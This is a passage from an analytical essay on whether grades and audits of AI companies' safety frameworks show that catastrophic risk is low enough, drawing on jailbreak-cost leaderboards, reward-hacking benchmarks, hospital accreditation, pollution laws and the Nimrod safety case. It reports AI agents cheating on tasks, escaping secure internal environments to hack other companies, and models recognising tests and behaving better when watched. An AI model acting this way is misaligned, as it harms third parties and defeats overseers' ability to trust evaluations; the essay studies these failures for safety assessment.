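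The public therefore has METR's conclusions but can't check much of the reasoning behind them. METR also acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. An audit can replace trust in the company with trust in the auditor, which is an improvement if the auditor is independent and competent, but readers still have to take the conclusions on trust.

### Who controls the access

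The terms of a review affect how justified that trust is. Anthropic could have blocked publication of METR's review of the February report's section on automated research, but it didn't, and it redacted nothing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under a similar veto in October for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic again redacted nothing. They based their review only on the company's internal version of the report.

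None of the four companies in the exercise could veto the industry-wide report, but any of them could have left without the public finding out. METR also admits that it needs good relationships with companies and that this affected its decisions, such as when it left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to its main assessment. Leaving out a weak claim is reasonable, but a reader can't tell how often the wish to stay on good terms was the deciding reason.

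Document graders have an advantage over auditors, who see more but depend on the company for access. SaferAI can give a company 0% without asking permission, and the company can't retaliate by withdrawing a document that is already public.

Anthropic has since offered better terms. On 15 October 2026 it announced that METR had begun to receive access like an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that there are six evaluators and that the company can't veto their findings. Anthropic still controls redactions, as the November assessment showed. Charnock and colleagues recommend a narrower right to redact sensitive information, along with continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a way to take serious concerns to the board.

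Most of this access is voluntary, although some laws have begun to require audits. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing a month before its announcement. A company that can choose its reviewers can favour the ones it expects to be lenient, so Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts and ways of paying auditors that don't make them depend on the companies they examine.

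### A safety case is also a document

The sceptics' conclusion can't be right about every kind of document. A safety case is also a document, and its purpose is to show that a system is acceptably safe. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a similar structure. It makes numbered claims, such as that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and supports some of them with narrower claims. It also lists ways the argument could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

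The argument about identical documents works against safety frameworks because they are mostly general promises, and very different companies can honestly make the same promise. It is much weaker against a document full of specific results. If a safety case reports that skilled testers needed 200 hours to get past a particular filter, a company whose filter fails in 10 hours can't honestly publish the same text. Two companies could publish identical safety cases only if their systems matched on everything reported, or if at least one company was wrong or lying.

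So the main obstacle is that nobody independent has checked the evidence, not that it is in writing. Jurkovic and colleagues could examine Anthropic's reasoning using the report alone, but would have needed more access to confirm the facts behind that reasoning. Once an auditor has confirmed those facts, a grader could reasonably use the document to judge adequacy, at least until the company changes its system.

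This narrows the sceptics' claim to the view that no grade of unverified promises can show adequacy. It still applies to every document-level rubric described above, since none requires anyone to check a company's evidence. It would not apply to a rubric that gave marks only for results an independent auditor had confirmed.

### Compliance and checklists

Auditors can verify every fact and still not show that a safety framework is adequate to the risk. Suppose a company's policy allows it to release a model if the model's filter stops at least 90% of attacks, and an auditor correctly confirms that the filter stops 92%. The company has complied with its policy, but 92% might still be far too low.

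None of the four example conclusions in the table above is a finding that residual risk is within a tolerance. Three of them concern whether a company followed a rule or hid something, and the AAL-1 example concerns a single ability. A higher level also doesn't mean a safer company, because an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

Brundage and colleagues recognise this problem. They want auditors to use regulations and industry best practice as well as the company's own policy, but they note that no accepted set of sufficiently detailed criteria exists yet. Security has many more standards, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026) finds that regulators and other organisations still lack practical ways to verify that companies comply with them. To judge adequacy, an auditor, like a grader, would need a risk tolerance and a model of how harm could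 happen.

Audits can also be reduced to checking paperwork. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron and Wirecard, where auditors failed to stop enormous frauds, and warn about auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients. Financial auditors have also focused on procedure in ways that can make them miss larger problems. Brundage and colleagues blame excessive self-certification for part of what went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX. An AI auditor who only checks that a risk committee exists would learn little more than SaferAI did, at much greater expense. To avoid this, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own tests, follow up unexpected findings and actively try to break the safeguards.

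### What a reader can still find

Taken strictly, the argument about identical documents also means that a framework's text alone can't prove it inadequate, since even an empty framework would be adequate for a company whose models couldn't hurt anyone. But graders often know something about the models from other sources. If a company with a model as good at cyberattacks as OpenAI's Astra published a framework with no safeguards against cyberattacks, a grader could give the framework an F without seeing the company's internal records.

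A careful reader can also find weak reasoning. METR needed Anthropic's help to learn that one employee had never answered the survey question directly. But Anthropic had already published the "<50%" option in its system card, the document describing the model's tests, so a careful reader could have seen that the survey was a poor basis for calling the risk "very low".

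## Does better process go with better safety?

Graders could defend their rubrics without seeing any internal records if companies with better frameworks were also safer. To check this, someone has to grade the frameworks, measure safety separately and compare the two. For AI companies, the evidence consists of one panel's grades and outside tests of a few dozen models. Medicine, environmental regulation and aviation have much longer records of whether good process goes with good results.

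### Two grades from the same panel

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies in summer 2026 on their safety frameworks and the harm their products do now. It also graded their existential safety, meaning their strategies and research for controlling much more capable systems.

| Company | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B- | D+ |
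| OpenAI | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | F |
| Z.ai | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Companies with better grades for their frameworks also seem to get better grades for current harms. If we convert the letters to numbers on the institute's scale, where a B- is 2.7 and an F is 0, the correlation between the two grades is 0.70. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect linear relationship, and 0 would be none. With nine companies, chance alone would produce a correlation this far from zero less than one time in twenty.

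But the top three companies account for nearly all of the correlation. Among the other six, it is 0.12. Meta has the best framework of those six but got a D- for current harms, while Z.ai and Alibaba, which have published no framework, got a C- for current harms. Their D- for frameworks reflects things like dedicated safety teams. Six companies are too few to rule out a real relationship, but these grades show no sign of one outside the top three.

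Even the 0.70 is somewhat suspect, because the two sets of grades aren't independent. The same seven panellists produced both, using evidence sheets from the same staff, and they knew which company they were grading. Someone who thinks Anthropic is careful might mark it up in both domains without noticing. Outsiders can't compare frameworks grades from some panellists with harms grades from others, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

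Current harms are also an imperfect measure of results. The institute calls benchmark performance a floor, and one of its reviewers said that passing these benchmarks amounts to "basic functionality". The domain counts serious incidents too, and a company with hundreds of millions of users will have more of them than a smaller company whose models are equally safe. Existential safety can't be used to check frameworks either, because it mostly grades process. The panel found that even the top three companies had no explicit strategy, and ranked them above the others for their research and their support of outside researchers.

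The panel's findings on whistleblowing may be more informative than the correlation because they compare a policy with the conduct it is supposed to govern. The institute assesses the quality of a company's whistleblowing policy separately from its track record. At OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba, reviewers found that the record fell short of the policy. The gap was clearest at Meta, whose policy scored reasonably well even though the company was enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising it.

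### The cost of defeating safeguards

A better check would use a measure of safety from people who had nothing to do with the grades. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) provides one. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tested four companies' models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biology or cyberattacks.

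Here are the results beside the scores that Stelling and colleagues gave the same companies' frameworks:

| Company | Overall score | Risk analysis | Risk treatment | Governance | Model tested | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 41% | 49% | Claude Fable 5 | Above $14,000 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 38% | 35% | GPT-5.6 Sol | Above $14,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 27% | 12% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
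| xAI | 16% | 21% | 5% | 16% | Grok 4.5 | $58 |

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the Claude and GPT models, so $14,000 is the estimated minimum cost of finding one. It found hundreds for the other two models. For Grok, $58 was enough to find a jailbreak that worked in every domain, and $24 to find one for cyberattacks alone.

The overall scores and the costs put the four companies in the same order. This is encouraging for defenders of process, but with so few companies the match could be luck. Four companies can be ordered in 24 ways, and two of those would match FAR.AI's results, which don't separate the top two. A rubric that scored companies at random would therefore match the results one time in twelve.

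The dates don't match either. SaferAI scored frameworks from 2025, and FAR.AI published its results in July 2026, after Anthropic and xAI had rewritten their frameworks. This mismatch probably doesn't explain the agreement, since the Future of Life Institute's 2026 framework grades put the four companies in the same order.

Scores on the separate dimensions track safety less consistently than the total does. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all got 21% for risk analysis, although Claude cost at least 240 times as much to break as Grok. The governance scores put the bottom two companies in the wrong order. Risk treatment fits best, which makes sense because it covers the safeguards themselves. But with four dimensions and only four companies, one was quite likely to fit well by chance, so I wouldn't read much into it unless it had been predicted in advance.

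A company's resources might also explain both results. Suppose half of all companies spend heavily on safety and half spend little. In this invented example, 80% of the heavy spenders have a good framework and 80% have strong safeguards, while only 20% of the others have each. Within each group, a company's framework tells us nothing about its safeguards. Out of 200 companies we would still expect:

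| | Strong safeguards | Weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Good framework | 68 | 32 |
| Poor framework | 32 | 68 |

A grader who used frameworks to guess which of these companies had strong safeguards would be right about two thirds of the time. But a company with a poor framework would not become safer by rewriting it, because safety here depends on spending. So even a solid correlation would support using grades to compare companies today, but it would not show that better frameworks make anyone safer.

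Wealth alone can't be the explanation, since Google is far richer than Anthropic. Spending on safeguards fits better. FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment, and says that every weakness it found has a defence that other developers already use.

FAR.AI's results also compare models with one another, which doesn't show whether any of them is secure enough. FAR.AI warns that a model without a universal jailbreak on its leaderboard is not certified secure. It bases its estimates on an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. $14,000 is also not much money for an organised group.

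### Agents that cheat

FAR.AI measured only misuse, so its results don't show whether a company's models behave well when nobody is trying to misuse them. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers both. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, which means cheating to get credit for a task without properly doing it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this test has 25 scenarios and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

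The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies SaferAI scored highest. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

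This is better evidence than the jailbreak costs in one respect, because the same two companies came out ahead on a different kind of failure. But Google's models differ widely. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash nearly eight times as often as Neon. A company gets one grade for its framework, so a customer can't use that grade to decide which of the company's models to trust.

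Gray Swan's tests of safeguards against biological misuse are another example of a model ranking well while its safeguards remain worryingly weak. Jailbreak attempts succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 11 of them for an even chance of success against Neon. Astra is clearly better, but the 24 or so attempts needed against it would take only an afternoon.

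It's also unclear how much cheating on ordinary tasks reveals about catastrophic risk. InternetUA cites August 2026 Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. This finding is a reason to take the benchmark seriously, but it doesn't show how often a model that cheats in 4% of runs would do something disastrous.

### Failures at the top of the table

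The best-scoring companies have had some of the most alarming failures. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that in summer 2026, AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. They describe no similar incident at Cohere, which has SaferAI's lowest score.

These incidents don't show that good frameworks go with more hacking. OpenAI and Anthropic have some of the most capable models, and a weaker model might not be able to break into anything. The companies may also be more likely to notice such incidents and disclose them. Any fair comparison based on incidents would have to adjust for how capable each company's models are and how likely the company is to notice and disclose failures.

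Planned tests avoid this problem because the tester chooses what to look for. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested four widely used AI platforms. GAO reported in *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, that the platforms produced viable attack plans. Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, identifies the platforms as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which come from the same four companies whose models FAR.AI tested.

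Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) adds that each plan took under 12 hours. GAO randomly assigned two platforms to a bombing scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid. Its summary identifies the platforms only by letter, so readers can't tell whether the companies with better frameworks did better.

These results are compatible with FAR.AI's. GAO needed only one usable plan from each platform, which is much easier to get than a jailbreak that works on most requests in a domain. The scenarios were also different, and perhaps the models were too. But Claude and ChatGPT were still open to at least one serious kind of misuse, so the $14,000 figure doesn't show that they were safe from misuse in general.

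### When graders disagree

So far the comparison has used SaferAI's and the Future of Life Institute's grades as if they measured the same thing. For Google DeepMind and Meta, the choice of grader matters a great deal:

| Grader | Material graded | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge review, 2023 | Answers to a UK government request | 75% | 48% |
| SaferAI | Framework only | 20% | 21% |
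| AI Lab Watch | Safety practices in general | 20% | 5% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2026 | Framework and related evidence | C | C- |

The Cambridge reviewers put Google DeepMind well ahead, but LCFI, the research centre that published the review, says the company lost marks for not yet having a published policy on capability scaling.

Stelling and colleagues say that their scores and AI Lab Watch's complement each other because they cover different things. Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments than Google DeepMind's on risk modelling, where Meta got the best score of the twelve companies, and on monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind's framework relies more on loose wording. AI Lab Watch also covers areas such as safety research, where Meta does much worse.

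This explains the gap well, but we still have to choose what counts as process. Meta got a D- for current harms. If we use SaferAI's score, Meta has a fairly good framework and poor results, which counts against a link between process and safety. If we use AI Lab Watch's score, Meta did badly on both, which is consistent with the link. Someone who chose the grader after seeing the results could support either conclusion.

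In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who built AI Lab Watch, doesn't "feel great about the numbers" and sees the site mostly as a collection of information, but thinks the numbers are much better than nothing. One reader asked what a score of 100% or 37% would mean, which is a fair question about every rubric in the table.

Noise in the grades can also hide a real relationship. Suppose the true correlation between process and safety is 0.8, but half of the variation in the grades is noise, and so is half of the variation in the safety measure. The correlation we would expect to observe is

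0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.4.

A weak correlation could therefore mean that process doesn't matter much, or that graders are measuring it badly.

### Twenty-five ways to grade a trial

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they combine the results of many clinical trials. They often want to give less weight to badly run trials, so they score each trial's quality from its published report. *The hazards of scoring the quality of clinical trials for meta-analysis* (Jüni, Witschi and colleagues, 1999) applied 25 quality scales to the same 17 trials. All the trials compared a newer form of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, with the standard form in surgical patients.

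For each scale, they compared the trials it rated as high quality with those it rated as low quality:

- On 6 scales, the newer drug had little or no advantage in the high-quality trials but did better in the low-quality ones.
- On 7 scales, it was the other way round.
- On the remaining 12, quality made little difference to the result.

A reviewer who trusted only the high-quality trials could therefore have concluded that the newer drug was better or that it wasn't, depending on which quality scale they used. The total scores were not significantly associated with the trials' results.

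One item within the scales did affect the results: whether the people judging if a patient had a clot knew which drug the patient had taken. When they knew, trials exaggerated the newer drug's benefit by 35% on average (95% confidence interval 1% to 57%). Two other items that researchers had good reason to care about had no significant association with the estimated benefit. These were whether staff could foresee which treatment the next patient would get, and how the trial dealt with patients who dropped out.

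The lesson about scoring applies well to AI, because rubrics for safety frameworks, like these scales, add up many items from a written account, and sensible people choose different items and weights. It is harder to apply the lesson about results. The researchers were looking for bias in the estimated effect of a drug, and they had 17 trials that measured the same thing. AI companies have no equivalent set of results.

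The finding about blinded assessment also only just reached statistical significance, so it wouldn't be convincing on its own. It is believable because it has an obvious explanation, which is that people who know which drug a patient took may see what they expect to see. Researchers could test frameworks the same way, by picking a single criterion with a clear causal explanation. For example, they could predict that companies whose frameworks require skilled outsiders to attack their safeguards will have models that cost more to break, then check this against later results from FAR.AI.

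### Accredited hospitals

Hospital accreditation allows a much larger test. US hospitals that treat patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, must show that they meet federal standards. Most are accredited by a private organisation, while a state agency inspects the others. Hospitals pay for accreditation, which has a better reputation than state inspection.

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that relied on state inspections. It used records of more than 4 million patients aged 65 or over, covering 15 common medical conditions and six types of surgery, and adjusted for how ill the patients were.

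| Outcome | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, in stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Accredited hospitals had about 4 fewer deaths per 1,000 medical patients than state-inspected hospitals, but this difference missed the researchers' strict preset threshold for significance. Accredited hospitals did have significantly fewer readmissions for medical conditions. Surgical results were about the same, and patients slightly preferred the state-inspected hospitals. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor, did not differ significantly from those accredited by a competitor.

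Every hospital in the study had gone through some kind of inspection, so the study doesn't show that inspecting hospitals is useless. Lam and colleagues could only find out whether the more prestigious kind went with better results. They also couldn't assign hospitals to a kind of inspection at random, so even the small differences might come from something else, such as size or location.

The study is somewhat discouraging for people who grade AI frameworks. Accreditors visit hospitals, watch staff at work and read internal records, yet their approval was only weakly linked to patient survival. A grader who has only a published document should probably expect an even weaker link. However, US hospitals have had decades to converge on similar practices, while the cost of breaking AI models varies more than a hundredfold. Differences that large are easier to detect with a crude grade.

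This kind of question also needs a lot of data. Even though about one in ten of the medical patients died within a month, it took thousands of hospitals to detect a difference of less than half a percentage point, and there will never be thousands of AI companies to compare.

### Laws that required a plan

The most encouraging evidence comes from pollution regulation. Fourteen US states passed laws that required factories to study their use of toxic chemicals and write a plan for reducing it. Under the Massachusetts law, for example, a factory had to make a plan but didn't have to carry it out. California's SB 53 takes a similar approach, except that AI developers also have to follow what they write.

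Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 factories to compare states with and without such laws, before and after the laws took effect. Factories that had to plan cut their reported toxic releases by nearly 30% more than expected without the laws. They were also more likely to change their production to use fewer toxic chemicals. The effect on releases faded after about six years.

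This design deals with much of the problem of company resources. A rich, careful factory might write a good plan and also pollute less, but it couldn't choose whether its state passed a law. States that passed these laws may still have differed in other ways, such as having stricter regulators. The factories also reported their own releases, often as estimates, and only for chemicals they used above a threshold quantity, so part of the drop could come from factories whose use fell just below it.

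Planning may have worked because the factory had paid for the toxic chemicals that went up its chimney, so managers who looked closely at their waste could find ways to save money. The easiest savings would come first, which might also be why the effect faded. An AI company that looks closely at its risks is less likely to find savings. A stricter filter costs money to run and annoys legitimate customers, and a pause in development can cost far more.

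Bennear's study also supports a slightly different claim from the one graders need. It found that factories with a duty to plan did better than factories without one. It didn't grade the plans, so it doesn't show whether factories with better plans polluted less. The equivalent finding for AI would be that companies improve when they have to write a framework. That would support a law requiring frameworks, but a rubric is supposed to distinguish between companies that already have them.

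### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance plane, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The British government asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and *The Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that leaking fuel had most likely touched a very hot pipe. The design flaws that made this possible had been in the plane for decades.

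The plane had a safety case, completed only the year before. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote it for the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that the safety case was full of errors and missed the most important dangers. A careful safety case would have been the best chance to prevent the accident.

The people involved mostly assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and writing the safety case became a paperwork exercise. When BAE Systems presented the work as finished, it had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, and it didn't tell its customer how many. QinetiQ, the independent checker, failed to do its job.

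This safety case might have scored quite well on a procedural rubric, because it had a list of hazards, a method for rating them, an independent adviser and formal approval by the customer. A grader who instead counted the hazards that were still open would have found the problem quickly. That number was in the records, so the failure came from what people checked as well as from what they could see.

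We can't estimate how often safety cases fail from one disaster. Haddon-Cave investigated the Nimrod because it crashed, and a safety case that prevents a fire doesn't lead to an inquiry. To find out whether safety cases work in general, we would need to compare aircraft that had them with similar aircraft that didn't. The Nimrod does show that three organisations can go through every step of a well-regarded process and still miss a fatal hazard. AI companies could easily make the same mistake, and they have far less than 30 years of experience with any of their models.

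### Feedback

The pollution laws and the Nimrod safety case both relied on organisations to examine their own risks, but only the factories got regular feedback, because they could measure their releases every year and see whether their plans were working. Nobody recognised any sign of the Nimrod's hazard in time, and each safe flight wrongly made people more confident.

Some AI risks are more like the factories' releases. A company can attack its own filters every week, count how often they fail, fix them and count again. Outsiders such as FAR.AI can do the same, and embarrass a company that does badly. If good process leads to good results anywhere in AI, it should do so with these risks, and the companies with better frameworks did do better on them.

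Other risks are more like the Nimrod's fuel leak, in that a company can have a thorough procedure and not learn that it has failed until the failure is serious. Procedures for finding unknown dangers, or for stopping a model from escaping the company's control, are examples. High marks for these procedures deserve less trust, even from a grader who is impressed by the jailbreak results. SaferAI's rubric treats the two kinds of criteria alike because it weights them by the importance of the practice, not by how quickly a company would find out that it didn't work.

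Reward hacking is an intermediate case. Gray Swan can count how often a model cheats on ordinary tasks, so developers can get feedback and improve. But nobody can yet check how well those counts predict what the same model would do with a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe.

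## Can anyone yet show that catastrophic risk is low enough?

An adequacy test is useful only if a company with good enough safeguards could pass it. Companies can measure frequent failures, such as AI models cheating on ordinary tasks, by counting them. But showing that a catastrophe is unlikely enough takes far more evidence than anyone has, because a catastrophe should almost never happen.

### Counting years without a failure

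Suppose a system has the same chance *p* of failing in each of *n* independent trials. The chance that it gets through all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. For large *n*, the answer is about

*p* = 3/*n*.

After *n* trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. Showing with that confidence that the yearly risk is below 1% therefore takes about 300 years without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

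Running many copies of a system doesn't solve the problem if the limit applies to the total risk from all the copies. A million copies produce a million system-years of experience every calendar year, but each copy also has to be a million times safer, so the company still needs 300,000 calendar years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion about aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. They calculated that if a system has run for a given time without failing, and we know nothing else about it, there is a 50% chance that it will run for at least as long again. To be 50% confident that a system will run for a billion hours without failing, we would therefore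 first have to watch it do so for a billion hours.

Engineers who already had good reason to trust the system would need less testing. Littlewood and Strigini considered whether a good development process could supply that trust. Suppose a company's process has produced *n* systems and all of them met the requirement. With no other information, the chance that the next system will meet it is

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

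After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves an 8% chance that the next system falls short. Even that estimate is probably optimistic, because the new system may differ from the old ones in ways nobody knows how to measure. An AI company with a perfect record over ten models would have only modest evidence that its process will make the eleventh safe enough. No AI company has such a record, because nobody has shown that the earlier models met a strict limit either.

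Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini analysed the failures of a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the common faults first, leaving the rare ones undetected. A fix can introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long period without failures before they can trust the repaired system.

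AI companies often change their safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company updated the safeguards on a model it had already released. In its tests, the updated system switched to a weaker model after a biology question about 85% less often. The update spared many legitimate users this inconvenience, but it also made a clean record under the old safeguards weaker evidence about the new ones.

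Simulation can speed up the counting. In a follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that cheaper computers had made very long tests possible. Other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test setup is trustworthy. Suppose an AI company simulates 300,000 years of use without a disaster, but there is a 2% chance that its model recognises the simulation and behaves better there than in real use. A cautious company would have to assume that a disaster would occur in that case, so it could not claim a risk much below 2%, no matter how many more years it simulated. This concern is realistic because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues warned.

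### Multiplying barriers

Engineers usually get round the shortage of evidence by combining several barriers. Each barrier fails often enough for them to measure its failure rate, and they multiply the rates to estimate how often all the barriers fail together. If three independent barriers each fail 10% of the time, all three fail together only

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time.

A few hundred tests of each barrier could support this estimate. Testing the whole system would take about 3,000 trials without a failure just to show that the failure rate was below 0.1%.

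AI companies have adopted the same approach. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) describes how developers train models to refuse harmful requests, add filters, and monitor use after release. Any one of these layers can be weak. For example, prompt injection uses crafted inputs to get round a model's safeguards. Developers reported that attackers using it succeeded within ten tries about half the time against models released between April 2024 and July 2025.

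The multiplication is valid only if the barriers fail independently. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a shared cause that defeats all three. The chance that they all fail is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 5.1%,

which is about 50 times higher than the first estimate. Adding another barrier of the same kind would hardly help:

| Barriers, each failing 10% of the time | Chance of a shared cause | Chance that all fail |
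|---|---|---|
| Three | None | 0.1% |
| Three | 5% | 5.1% |
| Four | 5% | 5.0% |
| Three | 1% | 1.1% |

A company in this position should focus on finding causes that could make several barriers fail at once, such as a configuration error that switches off several filters. A company can also be wrong about whether a barrier is in place at all. Constantin reported that Anthropic's filters for biological content were off for 11 months of exchanges with contractors.

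Barriers can fail together even if they share no defect. Littlewood and Strigini described experiments in which separate teams wrote different versions of the same program. Combining the versions made failures rarer, but by much less than if the versions had failed independently. One reason is that some inputs are difficult for every version.

The same could happen with filters. Suppose a fifth of jailbreaks are hard to catch, and each of three filters misses half of the hard ones and none of the others. Each filter then misses 10% of jailbreaks overall, but 2.5% get past all three, which is 25 times the 0.1% found by multiplying the three miss rates. An attacker who worked out which jailbreaks were hard would use only those and get through 12.5% of the time. Collman and colleagues warn that a company could cover 99% of the possible ways to attack and still stop only 1% of the attacks, because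 attackers look for the gap.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also combines barriers. Anthropic argues that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment (goals or behaviour their developers didn't intend) that it doesn't know about, and that if they do, its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Readers have to guess what probabilities these words mean. A 5% chance of such misalignment and a 40% chance that the safeguards then fail would give a 2% chance of both, while 0.1% and 20% would give 0.02%, a hundred times less.

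These two barriers could also fail for the same reason. A model with strong hidden abilities might both pass the tests for misalignment and evade the safeguards. One limitation Anthropic lists for its argument is that its models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes.

### A trial with 153 novices

A company needs fewer barriers if its model can't help much with a catastrophe. Capability tests alone are weak evidence that a model can't help much, because a low score shows only the least it can do, and a high score may not carry over to a real laboratory. A better test is to give people the model and measure whether they do better with it.

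Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received no instructions for the experiments and had to choose their own materials from an inventory. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. The assessors didn't know which group each participant was in.

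The main measure was how many participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four participants with AI models (5.2%) completed them, compared with five without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

Other results suggested that the models may have helped. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% in the other group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis added after seeing the data, they estimated that AI models make success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

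The trial couldn't settle whether AI models raise the success rate, because only nine people finished the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without them runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without models is 6.6%, models could have reduced it to under 2% or raised it to about 17%.

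This is much too imprecise for an adequacy test. The invented company discussed earlier would meet its limit if its model added 1 percentage point to an attacker's chance of success, but not if it added 3. A trial would need about 10,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 1 point from 6.6%.

The models are also old now. Participants started with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate of the risk. However, some things were easier for participants than they would be for an attacker, because participants didn't have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project.

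Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that relying on novices' lack of hands-on skill is a poor security strategy because the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the participants without AI models learned to grow cells, many more than Hong and colleagues had expected. But very few participants in either group completed all the core tasks, so inexperience was still a substantial obstacle to the harder work.

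### The judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic had to judge a much more capable model in November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, describes the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It then judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either.

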